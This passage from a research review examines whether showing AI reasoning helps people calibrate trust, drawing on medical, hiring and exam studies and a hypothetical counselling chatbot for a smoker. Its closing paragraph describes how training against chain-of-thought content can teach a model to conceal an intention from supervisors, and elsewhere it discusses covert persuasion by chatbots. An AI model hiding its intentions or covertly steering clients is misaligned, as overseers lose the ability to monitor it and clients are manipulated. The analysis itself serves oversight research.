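which is positive when *a* is above about 61%. Written reasons do better than the bare prediction when *a* is above about 58%. An accurate AI can therefore leave people better off even if their trust is badly calibrated. But this calculation assumes that people would follow a worse AI just as readily, and it treats all mistakes as equal. In the experiment, the AI's help raised accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points and on melanomas by only 0.5, so it mostly prevented false alarms.

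### Reasons written after the diagnosis

The written reasons played no part in the diagnosis, which a separate image model had already made. The researchers gave GPT-4V that diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason to a layperson using only the criteria it was certain of. In one case, the image model misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other. This reason was plausible, and it was one of the warning signs that participants had just learned to look for.

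The experiment therefore cleanly tests how plausible reasons affect readers. Its results apply less directly to chatbots that write their reasoning before their answer, because that reasoning may include doubts and false starts. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone.

People's average confidence rose by about two percentage points, whether the AI gave written reasons or only its prediction. When the AI was wrong, however, written reasons weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Zewe's summary of this finding in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the published paper, is that people were more confident in their wrong answers when they had a language model's help.

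Zewe also reports that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The closest result in the preprint relies on scores from three dermatologists, who rated each explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation scored poorly, accuracy rose by 9 to 12 points more with written reasons than with heat maps or similar images. There was no such difference when the explanation scored well. Poor written explanations therefore seem to persuade people more than poor visual ones, but "poor" here includes inaccurate explanations as well as vague ones.

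### Were physicians harder to mislead?

The 153 physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of various skin diseases and typed their three most likely diagnoses, with no patient history or examination. Without the AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's help added 21.5 percentage points. The AI itself was right in about 79% of cases.

Physicians gained most from the bare prediction (25.8 points) and least from written reasons (17.7), the reverse of laypeople, though this difference is not significant. When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever form the explanation took. The researchers conclude that physicians checked the AI against their own knowledge. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of the study, calls their expertise a "firewall".

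But physicians whose accuracy starts at about 11.5% have very little to lose. A physician could also replace his own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis without changing his score. Finding out whether physicians resisted bad advice would require knowing how often they adopted the AI's wrong answers, which accuracy doesn't measure.

Xu and colleagues' second measure has a similar problem. It counts people as "deferential" if they got every case wrong in which the AI was wrong. By this measure, deference was more common among 320 medical students who did the physicians' task than among the physicians. But someone who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would get two such cases wrong about 78% of the time, and so would usually count as deferential. The students may have scored as more deferential only because they knew less about skin.

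There is better evidence that written reasons helped physicians judge their own answers. Their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy without the AI (a correlation of 0.08), but the correlation was 0.49 with written reasons. Physicians may well be harder to mislead than laypeople, but the two experiments don't show by how much.

### Does it help to decide first?

Half the design concerned when participants saw the AI's answer. Some diagnosed each photograph before seeing the answer and could then change their minds. Others saw the answer from the start and reconsidered after it disappeared. Zewe and Columbia DBMI both report that people deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first, and Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

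The advice is sensible, but the support for it is weak. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders for both laypeople and physicians. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential laypeople by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant. The share rose more among physicians with written reasons, by 19 points, but that result depends on the same doubtful measure.

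Another experiment suggests that deciding first isn't enough protection. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), all 752 participants made their own decision before the AI gave its recommendation, but the AI's reasoning still swayed them.

### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

Chen, Gao and Liang studied hiring decisions rather than health. Participants acted as managers and decided whether to hire each of 40 candidates, earning a small bonus for each correct decision. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI had the same ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit. The researchers told them that the AI lacked this rating, which counted for more than either of the others in determining the right answer.

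One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. A second saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third saw three such lines.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with AI, same information | Agreed with AI, person knew more | Accuracy gained from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

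When people knew more than the AI did, either amount of reasoning raised agreement with the AI by about four percentage points, or roughly one extra decision in 25. Most people therefore still used what they knew. But the increase is in the wrong direction, because the AI's reasoning could not make up for the missing rating.

Chen and colleagues say that the reasoning "crowds out" people's own knowledge, citing the smaller accuracy gains in the last column. But those gains compare the second 20 candidates with the first 20, and the reasoning had slightly improved people's decisions about the first 20. Part of the shortfall is therefore due to higher starting accuracy rather than worse decisions later.

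The situation resembles counselling in that our smoker also knows things the chatbot doesn't, such as how he felt the last time he tried to quit. If he could read a tidy argument for nicotine patches, he might give his own experience a little less weight. But he may be harder to sway than the hiring managers, because he has lived with his smoking for years and they had only a number on a screen.

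### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In both of these experiments, the AI was usually worth following. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, made the AI's answers correct exactly half the time, so accepting all of them would be no better than tossing a coin. They recruited high school graduates and gave each eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow an argument about the physics or chemistry but couldn't solve the problem themselves.

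Each of the five conditions had 25 people. Everyone saw the AI's answer, either alone or with one of four texts: the full reasoning DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted).

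| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

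In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw arguments for and against. False trust was highest with no explanation. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell the difference.

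People who saw arguments for and against did accept the fewest wrong answers. This advantage would matter most where a wrong answer is dangerous, as with a drug interaction. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, so the seven-point difference from the group that saw nothing could easily be chance.

Participants felt best informed by the argument for the answer, which they said helped them understand how the AI had reached it in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model wrote that argument after the fact to justify the answer, so readers could learn the least from it about where the answer came from. Only the full reasoning came from the model that gave the answer.

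Confusing reasoning may be useful as a warning. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. If a developer cleans up a model's rambling reasoning before showing it to users, users may lose a sign that the model had difficulty with the question.

### Do people notice when the reasoning is bad?

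In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning to find out whether readers check it. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture and a short description of a social situation, the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind that verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. The rest left out a necessary step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

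| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and fabrications, and trusted the system less as a result. This is mildly encouraging, although the first question practically prompted them to look for errors. Missing steps were much harder to spot. They were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the ordinary reasoning of six models, appearing in 56% to 68% of cases.

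People who missed an error still trusted the system almost as if its reasoning had been sound (3.12, compared with 1.99 among those who caught an error). But a missing step can be harmless if it is too obvious to need stating.

The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning by swapping a few words, using ones like "might" and "perhaps" for a hedged tone and "clear" and "definitely" for a confident one. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases with the hedged tone, 47.0% with a neutral tone and 40.5% with the confident tone. Tone made no significant difference to agreement or trust.

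These percentages appear to cover both sound and flawed reasoning, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors, real or imagined, without making them worse at finding real ones. Either way, it discouraged criticism. Stating a model's guess as fact in a counselling step, such as "he is afraid of losing his break", might do the same.

Omissions from the stated reasoning would be the more serious problem in counselling. A supervisor can see if a step contradicts the transcript, but she is less likely to notice that the reasoning leaves out whether a man smokes to cope with grief, especially if she approves of the reply. The smoker might notice, since he knows what is missing.

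### When people don't ask for reasons

In the moral scenarios, people's trust in the system correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (0.82). People may trust a system because its conclusion seems right to them. Two older studies of health apps are consistent with this explanation.

Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, showed 750 healthy people in the UK a video of a chatbot diagnosing someone's headache. For half of them, the diagnosis was migraine. For the others, it was temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head. The chatbot then gave one of four explanations:

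- the symptoms that pointed to the diagnosis
- the number of people with the same symptoms who had received that diagnosis
- the symptom whose absence would have led to a different diagnosis
- no explanation.

The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust for either disease, although it came closer for temporal arteritis (p = 0.09) than for migraine (p = 0.65). Woodcock and colleagues suggest that people who already know what a migraine feels like don't need a reason to believe the diagnosis. But participants also considered temporal arteritis much more serious, so familiarity may not explain the difference. With only about 94 people for each combination of disease and explanation, the study could also have missed a small effect.

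Each explanation was a single sentence in a three-minute video, and the patient was someone other than the participant. The diagnosis always fitted the symptoms, so the study couldn't test whether an explanation would lead people to believe a wrong diagnosis. Still, the study is a reminder that adding a reason doesn't automatically increase trust.

Ryan, Hogg and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, interviewed 21 users of health apps about their attitudes to AI. One influence on their trust was what the researchers call "reasonable but not necessarily explainable output". In other words, these users cared more about whether advice made sense than about how the app had arrived at it. Several were more sceptical of AI advice about mental health than about physical health, because they thought mental health was harder to measure.

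The interviewees were aged 20 to 36, and the interviews took place in August and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. People who now see chatbots show their reasoning every day may have come to expect reasons. Even so, if people mainly judge advice by whether it seems reasonable, a fluent explanation could win their trust simply by making the advice seem reasonable.

### Length, fluency or confidence?

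Researchers have proposed several reasons why visible reasoning might persuade people. They may see length as a sign of quality, or the reasoning as proof that the AI has worked hard. They may find a fluent account easier to believe, or respond to its confident tone. Each would call for a different remedy, such as shorter text or more cautious wording.

Length seems the least likely explanation. In the hiring experiment, three lines of reasoning persuaded people no more than one did, and the written reasons about moles were only short lists. Apparent effort is harder to rule out. The hiring managers who saw no reasoning still knew that the AI was "thinking", so that knowledge alone can't explain the effect. But watching the reasoning appear word by word may have convinced people of the AI's effort more than a message on the screen did. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by showing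 some participants the AI's reasoning about an irrelevant candidate.

Xu and colleagues favour fluency as the explanation. A heat map takes work to interpret, while a written account connects what people see to a conclusion. Xu told Columbia DBMI that fluency can make an answer "feel more reasonable without making it more correct". This is plausible, but words differ from heat maps in other ways too. For example, someone who reads that a mole has an irregular border may look again and start to see one. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to compare polished and clumsy versions of the same reasons, and none of these studies did.

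The exam study gives some reason to doubt that fluency alone explains people's trust. People found the argument for the answer far more helpful than DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning, but accepted about the same share of answers with each (66.0% and 64.5%). If fluency were the main cause, the argument should have persuaded them more.

Confidence is the only candidate that researchers have varied while keeping the rest of the text almost the same. In the moral scenarios, a confident tone led people to report fewer errors but did not change their trust. It may therefore work by discouraging people from checking the reasoning, which would help bad reasoning more than good reasoning.

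A simpler possibility is that people treat reasons as evidence. If someone can't tell a melanoma from a mole, a list of warning signs gives them fair reason to lean towards melanoma, unless they know that the model would have produced an equally good list for any diagnosis. On this view, readers are persuaded because they lack the reasons on the other side, not because they are lazy or dazzled. Giving arguments for and against therefore seems worth testing further, despite the small sample in the exam study.

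It would also mean that visible reasoning influences people most on the subjects they know least about. The smoker probably knows less about the safety of the gum than about his own feelings about losing his break.

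## Does visible reasoning help clinicians decide when to trust a model?

In the skin-disease experiments, written reasons improved physicians' accuracy no more than a diagnosis alone did, even though clinicians should find it easier than laypeople to spot a bad reason because they know far more about medicine. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans.

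### Radiologists with three kinds of help

In this experiment, 101 US radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience diagnosed the same 20 patients. For each patient, they saw a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, then typed a diagnosis. The cases came from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

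- **Standard output:** one diagnosis, with a brief reason at most.
- **Differential diagnosis:** five possible diagnoses, most likely first, each with a short justification.
- **Chain of thought:** step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

The table shows how many percentage points each kind of output added to the radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI. Figures in italics are not statistically significant.

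| Output | Gain in accuracy | GPT-4's own accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | *5.0* | 75% | 63 words |
| Differential diagnosis | *2.5* | 65% (first choice), 80% (any of five) | 209 words |
| Chain of thought | 12.2 | 80% | 189 words |

The chain of thought also outperformed the standard output by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the differential diagnosis by 9.7 points. The radiologists rated the three kinds of help as about equally useful, so their ratings did not reflect these differences.

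### Was it the reasoning that helped?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's mistakes. But the groups also saw different diagnoses, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 15 without it.

One case matters more than it may seem. If the model is right in a fraction *a* of cases, a radiologist's accuracy is

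*a* × h₁ + (1 − *a*) × h₂,

where h₁ is the radiologist's accuracy when the model is right and h₂ is their accuracy when it is wrong. Suppose these are 90% and 30%. Raising *a* from 0.75 to 0.80 then adds 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 points, even if nobody reads the reasoning. That would be a large part of the 7.2-point advantage over the standard output.

The researchers dealt with this problem in two ways. One analysis adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with the standard output (p = 0.016). This analysis uses all 20 cases, but it treats every wrong diagnosis as equally misleading, even though some are near misses that would tempt any radiologist and others are easy to dismiss.

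The other analysis included only the cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or equally wrong. The sentence reporting the results is garbled, but it seems to give accuracies of 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 94.0% with the chain of thought and 95.8% with the differential diagnosis. The chain of thought had no significant advantage here, and the differential diagnosis did slightly better.

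Spitzer and colleagues reasonably reply that this analysis leaves out the cases in which the AI's help mattered most. The percentages fit a set of only eight cases (77.60%, for example, is 149 of the 192 diagnoses that 24 radiologists would make), and with accuracy already near 95% there was little room for improvement. But in the excluded cases, some outputs had a better diagnosis or explanation than others, so an advantage there may come from what GPT-4 got right rather than from how it presented its answer.

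Two further adjustments are hard to interpret. Adjusting for the radiologists' experience and IT skills raised the chain of thought's advantage over no AI to 15.1 points. The paper reports the chain of thought's advantage over the standard output as 7.0 points (p = 0.081), but the same numbers appear in a comparison with no AI. They probably describe the standard output's own advantage over no AI, which would put the chain of thought 8.1 points ahead of the standard output. Adjusting for decision time and text length cut the chain of thought's advantage to 4.6 points over no AI and 2.5 over the standard output. But length is part of what makes a chain of thought different, so this adjustment may remove some of the effect it was meant to isolate.

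A developer choosing between these prompts still has good reason to pick the chain of thought, since the radiologists who used it did best. It is less clear how much they gained from reading the reasoning. The researchers could test this by giving every radiologist the diagnoses from the chain-of-thought prompt but showing the reasoning to only half of the radiologists.

### Could they tell when the model was wrong?

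If seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists find mistakes, they should have rejected more of its wrong diagnoses when the reasoning was shown. Spitzer and colleagues counted a radiologist as following GPT-4 whenever both gave the same diagnosis. For the differential diagnosis, they compared the radiologist's diagnosis with GPT-4's first choice.

| Output | Followed when right, explanation correct | Followed when right, explanation incorrect | Followed when wrong, explanation correct | Followed when wrong, explanation incorrect |
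|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice far less often with the chain of thought than with the differential diagnosis, but they followed it just as rarely with the standard output, which contained little or no reasoning. Compared with the standard output, the chain of thought made them more likely to follow correct advice, mainly when the explanation was incorrect.

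With the chain of thought, radiologists followed right diagnoses at least as often when the explanation was incorrect as when it was correct. This also counts against the researchers' account, because if radiologists had been checking the reasoning to decide whether to believe the diagnosis, we would expect them to follow it less often when the explanation was incorrect. They may instead have recognised the right diagnosis once they saw it.

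All these figures rest on a few cases: GPT-4 was wrong in four with the chain of thought, five with the standard output and seven with the differential diagnosis, and these were not all the same cases. Radiologists who gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4 also did not necessarily follow it, because some would have made the same mistake alone. Comparing the wrong diagnoses with those of the group that had no AI would show how often this happened.

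Still, the high figures for the differential diagnosis need explaining, since doctors learn to consider alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so readers stop looking for anything that isn't on it. A plausible entry can mislead even if it is invented. 山下 (2026) reports in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？* that 44% of trainee doctors in a French study believed in a disease that a language model had made up.

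The list's poor results also complicate the case for giving people arguments for and against an answer, which seemed promising in the exam study. GPT-4's list included alternatives but gave only reasons in favour of each diagnosis. Readers may also need reasons against the leading one. A counselling step that listed five possible motives for smoking could have the same weakness if the man's real motive were not among them.

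GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, whether or not they had its help. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in *JAMA*, also raises the possibility that a physician's supervision sometimes makes an AI's decisions less accurate. Supervision is useful only if the supervisor overrules the model more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

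### Good arguments for wrong diagnoses

Researchers had found a related problem before language models wrote the explanations. In a 2024 trial, 220 US physicians read chest X-rays with advice that the researchers had prepared but attributed to an AI. Some physicians saw boxes drawn around the suspicious areas, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, accuracy was 92.8% with the boxes and 85.3% with the comparison X-rays. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. The boxes led physicians to agree with the advice faster whether or not it was right, but physicians did not rate them as significantly more useful than the comparison X-rays.

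The trial had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. It does suggest that an explanation can lead people to agree faster without making them more careful about what they agree with.

A Seoul National University Hospital study, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, looked at the quality of written reasons. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from one of two models. GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right 76% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-4o, which worked from the images. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a company blog post about the study, adds that readers first went through the cases without help and chose from a list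 of possible diagnoses.

Better reasons made readers less likely to reject right suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (1.71). Greater expertise made readers less likely to accept wrong suggestions (0.54). If a reader had a 30% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, better reasons would raise it to about 42%, and greater expertise would lower it to about 19%.

In one case, the lump in a woman's chest wall was a rare tumour of the lining of the lung. The model suggested a different tumour, synovial sarcoma, and supported this with an accurate-sounding description of the scan. Its explanation scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

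The researchers did not assign good and bad reasons at random, so the cause is uncertain. A wrong diagnosis that nearly fits the scan is easier to argue for, and readers might accept it even without the argument. But the finding on expertise is better evidence than the skin-disease experiments could offer, because it concerns wrong suggestions that readers accepted. Expertise reduced the risk but did not remove it, and an expert in chest scans may not have that protection when reading about a smoker's motives.

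### Evidence a physician can look up

In the experiments described so far, the model's reasoning was only text. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning that also includes a record of what the model did. It compared OpenAI's o3 with and without tools for searching the medical literature, examining parts of an image and running clinical calculators.

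In one case, a young woman with badly controlled asthma has a racing heartbeat. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it also started with adenosine, then noticed the asthma and looked up a guideline. It found that adenosine could dangerously narrow her airways and recommended verapamil instead, the correct answer.

A model can write "guidelines advise against this drug in asthma" without having looked at any guideline. A search record names a document that the physician can open to check whether the warning is there. She can also repeat a calculation. But the record doesn't prove that the search determined the answer, since a model could choose a treatment and then look for support. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that the record doesn't explain why the model chose a particular tool.

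Three physicians from separate US health systems judged 315 cases. They preferred the reasoning with tools in 84.1% of all cases and in 89.6% of cases about treatment. In the remaining 15.9% of all cases, they either preferred the other version or rejected both. The researchers attributed the preference most often to cited literature (44.9% of the preferred cases), followed by references to specific parts of the image (26.0%) and visible self-correction (24.9%).

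When physicians rejected the reasoning of a model that used tools, the most common reason was that it was circular (21 of 50 cases). In another 15, the model had found relevant evidence but misapplied it. Someone who opened the source would not spot this kind of mistake without knowing how the guideline applied to the patient.

### What a preference can't show

Physicians may prefer one piece of reasoning to another without acting on either. Yan and colleagues asked physicians which reasoning had the better logic and evidence, and which was closer to how they would reach a diagnosis themselves. These questions mostly measure plausibility. Tools also raised the share of cases in which o3's output contained the right answer from about 22% to 34.9%, so some of the preference may have been for the version that was more often right.

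The physicians also ranked the final answers from both versions and from GPT-4o, an older model, by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted a first-place ranking as trust and any lower ranking as distrust.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers ranked first | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Right answers not ranked first | 4.6% | 52.9% |

They call the first row over-reliance, but the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even if all three were wrong. A physician might have put a wrong answer first because it was the least bad, without intending to use it. In the second row, when both versions of o3 were right, only one could come first, so the other counted as distrusted. This may explain much of the 52.9%.

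The physicians could often tell good answers from bad ones. They ranked o3 with tools first in about 95% of the cases it got right and 24% of those it got wrong. But the model was wrong so often that 49 of its 154 first-place rankings (32%) went to wrong answers. The study had only three physicians and no real patients, so it is better evidence of what makes reasoning attractive to physicians than of when they would rely on it.

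### What physicians value in a model's reasoning

In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a larger group of physicians to judge the whole diagnostic process, including the questions put to the patient. This is closer to counselling, where a conversation can go wrong long before anyone gives advice.

For each of nine cases, three physicians and six language models questioned a simulated patient, made a diagnosis and proposed a treatment. Another 37 physicians, who each saw only some of the cases, scored these analyses on seven qualities and ranked them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did best overall, slightly ahead of senior specialists. Physicians working outside their specialty came last.

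A high rank was most closely linked to whether the analysis seemed acceptable and safe to act on (a coefficient of 0.58 in the researchers' model). The coefficients for the logic of the questions (0.44), the accuracy of the diagnosis (0.36) and the soundness of the reasoning (0.33) are too close together to put in a firm order. Still, they suggest that physicians considered more than whether the diagnosis was right, even though one told the researchers beforehand that clear questioning was no help if the diagnosis was wrong.

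Some physicians were wary of diagnoses that a model had not justified. One complained that a model had suggested tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests. Gemini correctly diagnosed a rare neurological case, but its reasoning was incoherent. Doubt is sensible in both cases, because a model that reaches the right diagnosis without the evidence may not do so next time.

These physicians saw a reference answer beside each analysis, so they already knew whether a model had reached the right diagnosis when they judged whether its reasoning was sound. Their scores for accuracy and soundness were strongly correlated (0.76). They also disagreed with each other a good deal. Their agreement ranged from about 0.39 to 0.67, depending on the case, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). They might have agreed less without the reference answers.

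### Supervising a chatbot without a right answer

A counsellor who supervises the smoker's chatbot has no reference answer to check the model against, because no scan can show whether the smoker is afraid of losing his break. Her expertise in motivational interviewing would help her notice that a reply is pushing him, but it may not help her notice that the model has misunderstood him.

She can still check parts of an intermediate step, as in these invented examples:

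| Part of the step | What she can check it against |
|---|---|
| "He says the cigarette is his only break" | The transcript |
| "He is afraid of losing it" | His later messages, or a question to him |
| "Reflect both sides" | The reply, and the principles of MI |
| "The gum is safe with his other medicines" | A list of his medicines and a drug database |

A quotation from the transcript serves much the same purpose as a cited guideline in Yan and colleagues' study. If the step quotes the smoker's own words for every motive, the supervisor can see how much the model has inferred beyond them. PsyProbe already has a similar rule. But the quotation would not settle whether "it's my only break" expresses fear, resentment or a fact about his working day, just as finding the right guideline didn't guarantee that o3 applied it correctly.

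The experts who judged MIThinker's thoughts were willing to disagree with the model, but that doesn't show they disagreed when it was wrong. To measure calibrated trust, researchers would have to know which interpretations were wrong. They could ask clients after the session what they had meant, then check whether supervisors accepted the model's correct interpretations more often than its mistaken ones. Clients don't always understand their own motives, but their answers would be a better standard than another expert's guess.

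Waiting to see whether the smoker quits would tell the supervisor little about any single step. Most attempts to quit fail for reasons that have nothing to do with one reply, and a misunderstanding may do no harm. Doctors can miss even clearer feedback. Digital Health Insights describes a study in which doctors failed to notice an AI system's errors in classifying patients, even when they saw evidence that the patients had not recovered. The doctors did no better than laypeople had in an earlier study, although the effect may be weaker in real practice.

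The radiologists also had no time limit and only 20 cases, while a supervisor might have hundreds of conversations to look through. Each reply would come with a step that may be much longer than the reply itself. If she reads only the steps to save time, she may miss what the smoker wrote.

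## Who should see the reasoning when the aim is to change someone's behaviour?

Suppose the chatbot writes this step before it answers the smoker: "He is ambivalent. Soften his reasons for smoking, then ask why he wants to stop." A supervisor trained in MI would consider this normal, because softening sustain talk is one of the skills that raters score. The smoker might read "ambivalent" as a criticism and "soften" as proof that the chatbot is trying to manipulate him. He would be reading about himself, in a text meant to change his behaviour, whereas the radiologists in the previous section read a model's reasoning about somebody else's scan.

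A developer has four main choices. The wording in the table is invented.

| Who sees the step | What the smoker sees |
|---|---|
| The client, in full | "He is ambivalent. Soften his reasons for smoking, then ask why he wants to stop." |
| The client, as a summary | "You have mixed feelings about stopping. I'd like to hear why you want to." |
| Only a clinician | Nothing, though the service may tell him that a counsellor reads the notes |
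| Nobody | Nothing |

The summary is kinder, but it leaves out the plan to soften his reasons for smoking, which is the part he is most likely to object to. A summary can accurately describe how the model interpreted him and still hide the model's aim.

### The case for telling the client

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, a leading advocate of explainability, would add explicability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics, which include respect for autonomy. In counselling, the argument would be that people can't freely accept or refuse an attempt to change their behaviour if they don't know what it involves.

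Telling users that they are talking to an AI doesn't reveal the purpose of its influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, cite Carroll and colleagues and the philosopher Robert Noggle for the view that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals its purpose. Some counselling prompts don't even allow the model to reveal that it is an AI. Yang and colleagues gave this instruction in both MindfulMI and their version of Chain-of-Strategy. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that users know they are talking to an AI.

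The smoker can also correct mistakes that nobody else would notice, including those in a record like PsyProbe's. If he could read "he is afraid of losing his break", he could reply that he is not afraid but angry that he gets only one. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes an application called Latent Mirror, which has not yet been built. It would show people what a model had inferred about them, with the passages behind each inference, and let them change those inferences. In one example, the model infers a chronic illness from a symptom that the person mentioned once.

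An ordinary reflection also lets the smoker correct a guess, but only if the guess appears in the reply. A stage-of-change label or an assumed motive could shape the whole session without the AI ever mentioning it.

Young people who discussed this question mostly wanted to see everything. Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026), in *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, held workshops with 32 of them about Mia, a chatbot originally designed for mental health professionals in Australia. Participants liked that Mia explained how it had interpreted a message, because they could then judge the interpretation themselves. One would have been "a bit annoyed" to discover a view that only clinicians could see. Some worried that a bleak prediction about their mental health could put people off seeking help, but the prevailing opinion was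 that hiding information from users is disempowering and unethical. However, participants stated these preferences in a workshop, and they might feel differently if they read "soften her reasons for drinking" about themselves.

### The case for keeping it back

In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali and colleagues emphasise that clients in MI are meant to discover their own motivation, which is a reason to keep the step private. If a panel shows a smoker the sentence "his real motive is his daughter", he loses the chance to discover that for himself, even if the statement is correct. Seeing it may also prompt him to argue against quitting.

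Showing a client the AI's reasoning can also influence the client. Written reasons led laypeople to follow an AI's diagnosis of a mole without helping them notice its mistakes, and a confident account of a client's motives might persuade him in the same way. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested visible "thinking" with 234 people, who each told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had brought up a difficult feeling. Before the chatbot made its suggestion, one group saw a statement of its aims that stressed emotional support, a second saw one that stressed expertise, each for five seconds, and a third saw no statement.

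On a scale from 0 to 100, perceived empathy averaged 55.6 with the supportive statement and 45.8 with no statement. The expert statement raised ratings of understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6. Yet the same prompt produced the suggestions for all three groups, so the statements that raised these ratings apparently had no part in producing the advice and did not explain it.

The five-second pause may explain some of this effect, because the third group had no such pause and several participants took it as a sign of effort. The statements also described only the chatbot's good intentions and did not analyse the person. Even so, some participants found the sympathy fake or patronising, and others were disappointed when an impressive statement led to ordinary advice.

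If a reasoning step has no effect on the reply, the smoker, like the supervisor, could wrongly think that correcting it changed the reply.

Showing the step to clients could also change what the model writes. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that penalising certain content in a model's chain of thought can train it to hide a bad intention rather than drop it. A developer who finds that clients dislike the word "soften" might train the model not to write it. The model could still soften the smoker's reasons, but the supervisor would no longer be able to tell from that step.

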